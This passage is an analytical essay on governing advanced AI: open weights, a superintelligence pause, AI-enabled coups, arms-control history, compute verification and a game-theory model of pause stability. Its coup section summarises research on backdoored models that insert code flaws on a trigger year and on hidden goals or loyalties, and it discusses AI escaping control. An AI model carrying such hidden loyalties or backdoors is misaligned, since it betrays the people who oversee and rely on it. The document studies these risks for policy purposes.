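Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2024 for publishing powerful models, partly because large institutions with more compute could then keep smaller malicious users in check. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants developers to prioritize technology that helps defenders, such as vaccines and secure software.

1. A small group with sole control of powerful AI is more dangerous than many people with access to it. (Partly a value judgement.)
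2. When attackers and defenders have similar AI, defenders usually win. (Empirical.)
3. Capabilities spread too fast for anyone to gain a decisive lead. (Empirical.)
4. If one AI system escapes control, people can use other systems to contain it. (Empirical, but a forecast.)

The short gap between American and Chinese models supports the third premise for now. Whether the second holds probably depends on the kind of attack. Defenders can use AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers find them, but a new virus may spread long before anyone has a vaccine. James Fearon, who doubts that AI will overturn nuclear deterrence, worries more that it will help terrorists and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. Nobody can recall a published model if defenders turn out to be losing.

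Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that the strongest models are expensive at first and become cheap later, so society can use the time in between to prepare. How well this works depends on how long that time is. The current 93-day gap between American and open-weight models may be enough to repair a web browser, but the first fully tested Covid vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, and Britain's switch to new encryption will take years.

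Open weights also distribute power less equally than their supporters suggest. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each, so a user would need about ten Nvidia H200 chips just to load the model. A government with 100,000 chips can run thousands of copies at once. Publishing a model protects people from being cut off, as foreign users were in June, but a state with far more compute can still do more with it.

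### Nobody builds it until it is shown to be safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable.

1. Nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. (Empirical.)
2. Losing control could be impossible to reverse. (Empirical, but a forecast.)
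3. Weaker or more specialised AI can provide many of the benefits in the meantime. (Empirical.)
4. States can detect a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden return to development, in time to respond. (Empirical.)
5. It is wrong to impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. (A value judgement.)

The incidents of 2026 give the first premise some support. Even a small risk might be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that scientists feared the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and that the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk at three in a million. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the risk from losing control of AI at 10%, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

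Delaying superintelligence could also lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths. But if the delay lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million or so of the people alive today. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether researchers would use the time to make AI safer.

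Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want the abilities a ban would cover, such as hacking, so each side would expect the other to continue in secret. Katzke and Futerman reply that a treaty need only cover projects to build superintelligence, which they expect can be told apart from most other AI projects by their size. They also argue that verification need not be perfect, because states that fear a race have little reason to cheat. Their first point is harder to accept now that companies develop frontier models for office work and coding as well as research. MIRI notes that a better general model is usually better at AI research too, and suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the amount of compute in one place. Inspectors could check these limits more easily, but people would lose some of the benefits of ordinary AI.

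A ban based on compute would also become less reliable over time. As methods improve, developers will need fewer chips to build the same system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Rendall and colleagues, expect this to make large data centres unnecessary eventually. A pause could therefore give researchers time, but it would probably not last forever. Governments would also have to agree on who decides whether superintelligence is safe and which tests to use, since nobody can test a finished system without building it.

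### Seizing power inside the leading state

Until now, people who wanted to seize a country have needed help from many others, and a coup could fail if enough of them refused. In Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. In Seoul in December 2024, many of the soldiers sent to the National Assembly held back, and lawmakers voted against martial law within hours.

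Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could make such helpers unnecessary. They describe three main dangers:

- A head of state or company replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey one person.
- Someone builds a hidden loyalty into AI systems that the army and other institutions then adopt.
- A few people in the leading project keep for themselves an AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

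Nobody is known to have attempted such a coup, and drones still need people to build, arm and repair them. But researchers have shown that hidden behaviour is possible. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a 2025 exercise, three of four teams discovered a hidden goal that Anthropic researchers had given a model. The fourth team was the only one without access to the model's parameters and training data. Outside inspectors may therefore be able to find a hidden loyalty, but only if the project gives them such access.

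A less sophisticated attempt may have happened already. xAI blamed Grok's 2025 remarks about South Africa on an unauthorised change. A careful change to a system used only by the military would be much harder to notice.

Katzke and Futerman see this as another way in which racing defeats its own purpose. The usual reason for wanting an American victory is to protect liberal democracy, but a race would give a decisive advantage to one company, one project leader or part of the security establishment. The system would be built quickly and in secret, so the public and most of Congress would have little say. Fearon argues similarly, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that if AI really could give its owner almost unlimited power, no form of accountability would be strong enough to make even one's own government trustworthy.

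One safeguard would be for AI to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. But a system that can refuse its operators' orders is harder to correct if its judgement is wrong, and someone has to decide in advance which orders count as illegal. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over a version of this problem when the company wanted to prohibit some legal uses.

Davidson and his co-authors also recommend outside audits and giving several institutions access to the strongest AI, so that none has it alone. The United States has some of this protection by accident, because three competing companies have models of similar strength. A single national project, like the one a congressional commission recommended in 2024, would remove this protection. The White House accord would not replace it, because the accord covers only the companies' conduct.

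China has no independent courts to stop a leader, and the army answers to the Communist Party. The main restraint is that other senior officials could, in principle, remove him. AI loyal to one person would weaken those officials too, so they have their own reason to fear a superintelligence project under a single leader's control. Outsiders don't know whether any of them see it that way.

### Comparing the five answers

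| Answer | Who must be trusted | If they are malicious or mistaken | What excluded states would do | What restrains the holder at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state or alliance leads | Its leaders and the companies that build the system | They could dominate everyone or lose control, and outsiders could do little | Race, steal the system or attack it | Courts, legislators and the press, if they can see the project |
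| Rivals threaten sabotage | Leaders and intelligence agencies on both sides | A false alarm could start a war; a missed project could win | Depend on a great power, or try their own sabotage | Very little; the threat limits foreign dominance, not repression |
| A joint project | The member governments and the project's staff | One mistake could affect every country | Ask to join or build a rival | Other members' votes and inspectors |
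| Wide distribution | Nearly everyone with enough chips | Many small harms, and possibly a very large one; nobody can recall the models | Use the published models, but try to get more chips | Opponents and companies with similar AI |
| Nobody builds it yet | Inspectors, and whoever judges that it is safe | A secret project could win, or people could wait needlessly | Build it themselves unless others stop them | The ban itself, though officials gain power over chips |

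The case for keeping a national lead depends most on the character of one government, while the other options spread trust more widely. Wide distribution does the most to prevent a coup by a small group and the least to prevent terrorism. A joint international project would keep any one country from monopolizing the most capable systems, but the project itself might become a monopoly.

Some of the answers can be combined. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could lead states to accept inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the threat might give states time to cooperate, but remain unsure whether that is worth the risk of war. A pause could also come before a joint project.

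The answers differ in how easily people could undo a mistake. Governments that paused unnecessarily could start again after losing some time. Nobody can take back a published model, and a state that let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage might never be able to reverse it. This favours trying restraint first, but only if each side can detect cheating by the other before falling too far behind.

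## Agreements between rivals: what has held and what can be checked

Rivals have rarely agreed to limit their weapons, but some of the limits lasted for decades. Whether a limit held depended largely on what each side could see of the other's work and whether it would notice cheating in time to respond.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and any plant that could make material for bombs. The American experts who drafted an earlier version had concluded that inspection alone would fail, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for weapons. Under the plan, only the authority could run such plants, so a country running its own would break the rules whatever it intended.

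The Baruch Plan failed partly because the two sides disagreed about the order of the steps. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until controls were working inside the Soviet Union, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted controls. Each side wanted the other to give up its protection first. The plan would also have stopped the great powers from vetoing punishments, leaving the Soviet Union facing a Security Council full of American allies. Stalin was already building a bomb with the help of spies, and the Soviet Union tested it in 1949.

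A joint AI project would raise the same problem, because the United States would have to open its laboratories while it was ahead and China would have to admit inspectors before it had caught up.

### Missiles that satellites could count

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both had satellites that could photograph missile silos. Their first agreement on strategic arms froze the number of launchers (silos and submarine tubes) because satellites could count those but could not see inside a missile. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them, and neither country had to admit inspectors.

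The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers. The freeze held, but both countries began putting several warheads on a single missile, which satellites could not count, and their stocks of warheads kept growing. An AI agreement that limited only chips could similarly push developers to compete harder on algorithms.

A companion treaty limited missile defences. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet leaders denied the violation until 1989, when they admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar. The radar took years to build and never came into operation, so the Americans had plenty of time to object.

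The two countries went further in 1987 and agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles. For 13 years they also lived beside a missile factory in each country and checked what left the gates. Inspection made such agreements possible, but it could not ensure that either government would keep them. The United States abandoned the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

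### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which claimed to make civilian medicines but secretly developed weapons. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and American intelligence suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

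Biopreparat could stay hidden because weapons and vaccines need much of the same equipment, and the two kinds of plant look alike in satellite images. Civilian and military work on frontier AI are also hard to separate, but frontier AI needs far more electricity and much rarer hardware than a laboratory growing bacteria. Still, Biopreparat shows that a project with thousands of staff may not leak quickly.

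### When inspection endangers the inspected state

A state may refuse inspectors even if it has nothing illegal to hide. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why arms control is so rare when arms races are so expensive. They found that inspectors who see enough to be sure a state is complying may also see enough to help an enemy defeat it. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they cannot reach an agreement even if both want one.

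One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq complained that UN weapons inspectors were spying for the United States, and in January 1999 American officials admitted that spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq the month before.

Inspection can be especially dangerous for a weak state that relies on secrecy to look strong. In 1955 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected an American proposal that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air. The flights would have shown how few of his weapons could reach the United States. The 1972 freeze was easier to accept because satellites could already see the silos, so the agreement revealed little new.

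The danger of AI inspections depends on what inspectors examine. A rival that counts a country's chips learns how much compute the country has and where it is, which would help the rival plan an attack, though satellites can already find the largest data centres. Inspecting the models is much riskier because, unlike a missile inspector, anyone who can read a model's parameters may be able to leave with a copy. Inspectors might also discover military or intelligence work in the same data centre that is unrelated to the agreement.

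*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this trade-off among the main challenges, along with the difficulty of proving a negative. Inspecting declared data centres can show that they follow the rules, but it can't prove that there are no secret ones.

### How inspectors could check an AI agreement

Most verification proposals begin with compute, because developers can't build frontier AI without it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes it as one of the most promising things to verify.

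Inspectors would first count chips. They would start with factories' production records, subtract the chips that owners had declared or scrapped, and look for the rest. At each data centre they would count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that states could start this immediately if they gave inspectors access. The count would have to be accurate to well within 1%. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, a 1% gap would be 200,000 chips, twice as many as xAI installed in its first large data centre in 2024.

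Inspectors would then audit what the chips were doing. Developers usually train a large model on thousands of chips joined by fast connections, but a finished model can answer customers on much smaller groups of chips, so inspectors could measure or limit the traffic between groups. However, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks for rewards can look much like a finished model answering customers.

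To monitor a training run, inspectors would ask the developer to declare it in advance and save copies of the model along the way. They would choose some of these copies at random, repeat the calculations that led from one to the next, and compare the results. They could also check randomly chosen chips for undeclared work:

chance of finding a violation = 1 − (1 − share of chips breaking the rules)^(number of checks)

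If one chip in a thousand were doing undeclared work, 3,000 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. This assumes that inspectors can recognise a violation and can check any chip, including those the owner would rather hide. Repeating a calculation to check it also requires the developer's data and code, and the results can differ slightly even when the developer has been honest, because chips round numbers differently.

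A chip's reply time could also show that it is within a certain distance of a trusted computer. A signal in an optical cable travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. That can show that a chip is not in a distant country, but not which building it is in.

| Method | What it can miss | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, electricity records and informants | Small sites, and what the chips in a known site are doing | In use by intelligence agencies |
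| Counting chips | Smuggled chips, and those sold before good records began | Possible now, with access |
| Auditing data centres | Forbidden training that looks like permitted work | Partly possible now; no rivals have tried it on each other |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Runs that nobody declared | Research stage |
| Chips that report their location or use | Chips whose owners have tampered with them, and older chips without the feature | Location checks exist; secure reports of use are at the research stage |

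*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also proposes inspecting chip factories and interviewing AI developers' staff. Interviews could reveal a secret project that counting chips would miss, as Pasechnik's did, but the staff would need protection from their own government.

The most convenient ways to verify an agreement are the least trustworthy. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, warns that chip owners could probably exploit security flaws to evade remote monitoring. Owners in a rival country may also fear that a chip designed to send data to inspectors would secretly send data to American spies. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having installed.

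In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose tracking chips, limiting the number of calculations used in training, and banning some kinds of research. They believe this would be enough to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it today, but concede that better methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist. The research ban would be the hardest part to verify, because a new algorithm takes up almost no space and a researcher can carry the idea abroad.

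### Plan A: a worked proposal

The most detailed public scenario for such an agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, released on 9 July 2026. The group is best known for a 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, in which a race ends badly. The group's *AI 2040* introduces Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

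The two countries agree in 2029 to continue development under shared rules until 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and then pause for five years. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters. Research also becomes transparent. Other countries with large AI programmes or important parts of the chip industry join later. There is no world regulator. Each government regulates its own companies and can check what the others are doing.

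The cost of monitoring looks manageable. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. The plan assumes that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments can declare, and it would exempt ordinary phones and laptops. A leading AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 costs about $40,000. Hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, because they have too little memory and communicate too slowly.

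The planners expect a secret project using smuggled chips to fall behind the open ones. That expectation is reasonable while the open projects are advancing, but they stop during the pause, so even a slow secret project could eventually overtake them.

Plan A therefore includes ways to undo progress if the agreement collapses. Each side could hold a switch that disables chips the other has installed since the agreement. Countries could also build new data centres on foreign soil within easy reach of the rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without attacking a great power's own territory. These measures would make cheating less attractive, but a hacker who gained control of the switch could disable a country's newest computers, and a government might use the switch after a false alarm. Mongolia and Canada would also have to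 agree to host data centres that might be attacked.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor each other's compute but gives them no procedure for making decisions together. Inspectors might agree that a laboratory had trained a certain model and still disagree about whether it was safe. American and Soviet negotiators had an easier task because there was a clear answer to whether a silo exceeded the limit.

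### How long a pause could hold

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tests when two countries would keep to a pause like the one in Plan A. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took several numbers from the AI Futures Project and chose others, including how much each country values winning. The results are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts.

In the model, a follower is six months behind a leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because about 81% of the follower's early progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer.

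Suppose both countries agree to pause for three years. They stop making their AI more capable but keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause has more compute, so it catches up faster. The gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed, but the leader has less time to discover the programme and respond.

Each country values cooperation at 2.5, an unanswered breakout of its own at 3.2 and an open race at 1. If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts its programme and both are back in a race. The expected value of cheating is therefore

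(chance of escaping) × 3.2 + (chance of being caught) × 1

This equals 2.5 when the chance of being caught is about 32%. Inspectors can deter cheating without catching most cheats, because a failed breakout leaves a country 1.5 worse off, while a successful one leaves it 0.7 better off. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. By Gan's formula, catching it 90% of the time would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for.

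As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the chance of detection at 32%. Eventually, after paying for this monitoring, each country gains less from cooperating than from racing.

| Month of the pause | Time for a secret programme to catch up | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 1 |
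| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 1 |

The values cross at month 18.9, when a secret programme would need about 6.9 months to catch up. This date depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
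| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | It never starts |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer, so each country has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for inspections. At month 31.8, the remaining pause is only as long as the time a cheating country would need to catch up, so the model no longer applies.

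Equal compute is a problem because the follower would no longer depend on learning from the leader. It could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If China's chip industry caught up with America's, a pause could become harder to sustain even if American models kept the same lead. But if monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could start even between countries with equal compute.

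Gan's central point, that a breakout gets faster if chips keep accumulating during a pause, does not depend on the exact dates. An agreement that also froze compute would prevent this speedup, though countries would then have fewer chips for hospitals and businesses. Plan A's switches would provide some of the same protection by letting a rival disable the newer chips after it discovered a breakout.

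The result could change if any of several assumptions is wrong, including the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the leader while the leader was paused, but the leader would still reach the most advanced level of AI first, at month 39.6, after the pause ended. The follower would gain from cheating only if it could use its lead before then, for example in a cyberattack.

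The threat to restart must also be believable. Gan's main example assumes governments see a much lower risk of catastrophe than the AI Futures Project does. At the project's higher level of risk, a race looks so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breakout. Safety research during the pause makes the threat believable after about six months, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

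The benefit of a pause is uncertain too. In the simulation, a two-year pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI, and from 99% to 79% if it can't.

Gan counts the money and staff needed for monitoring, but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman's research suggests that revealing these secrets can be the bigger drawback. Two governments might therefore refuse an agreement that looks affordable in Gan's model.

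### What the current arrangements bind states to do

The existing arrangements between governments are far weaker than Plan A.

| Arrangement | Legally binding | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on AI | No | Whether officials meet, if they announce it |
| US–China incident channel | No | Little; a government could stay silent about an incident |
| US–China understanding on military decisions | No, and no joint text has been published | Almost nothing |
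| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No treaty yet | How states vote and what they propose |
| Summits on military AI | No | Which states endorse the declarations |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | No; it is only a proposal | Nothing yet, though it would include independent checks |

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

During Xi's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using its new name for all AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November 2026". *US and China agree a super intelligence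 dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text used "AI" throughout.

The channel is still mostly an idea. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Public statements also leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

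Some people have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A warning that an AI system had escaped could help both countries, since neither would gain from its spread. But the government sending the warning would have to admit that one of its laboratories had lost control, and might reveal a weakness its rival could exploit. The channel also depends on the other side answering, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

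It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since the September agreement. Officials discussed AI alongside trade a few days before the summit, in exchanges that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called constructive. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The November round was still due a week later, and by early December no public report had clearly confirmed that it took place.

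How useful the meetings are may depend on which officials attend. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the United States sent technical experts to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The two governments also must decide whether to discuss open-weight models and chip controls, the issues that matter most to their rivalry.

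Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Inspections by an international body would probably count as global governance, but inspections the two countries carried out on each other might not.

### Human involvement in military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

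China's account is much shorter. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which says Xi called for cooperation on safety risks and for AI to remain "under human control". It does not mention military decisions. Official summaries leave out many things that leaders discuss, so this doesn't show that Bessent was wrong. But when Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments reported it. Without a matching Chinese statement, the 2026 understanding is weaker evidence of what China has accepted.

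Bessent also described it in two ways, referring first to "any military decisions" and then saying that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single lorry would break the first version but perhaps not the second. The word "involved" is also vague. Officers approved the strike on the Minab school, so that strike would have complied with either version.

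Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Checking compliance would be harder than counting missiles, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Inspectors could examine a weapon's software and records after an attack, but few armies would let a rival see them. The understanding may still be useful if it leads commanders to keep people in charge of the most dangerous decisions, particularly those involving nuclear weapons.

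### UN talks, summits and the Manchester Compact

A UN group of experts in Geneva has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement, and it has not produced a treaty. The UN General Assembly can vote by majority, but its resolutions on these weapons are not binding. In November 2025 one of its committees voted 156 to 5 for a resolution calling for work towards an agreement. The United States and Russia voted against it.

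A separate series of summits covers military AI more broadly, including targeting software such as Maven. At the February 2026 summit in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. The states that endorsed it took on no legal duty and agreed to no inspections.

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed using the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

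The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so a G20 compact could cover all the main rivals. But G20 declarations do not bind members, and the United States has already asked the group not to govern AI, as Stan reported. Independent checks would add the most to what states can now verify, but Washington would probably resist them hardest. Members might agree more easily on reporting incidents, which could give other countries warnings that would go only to Washington and Beijing through the US–China channel.
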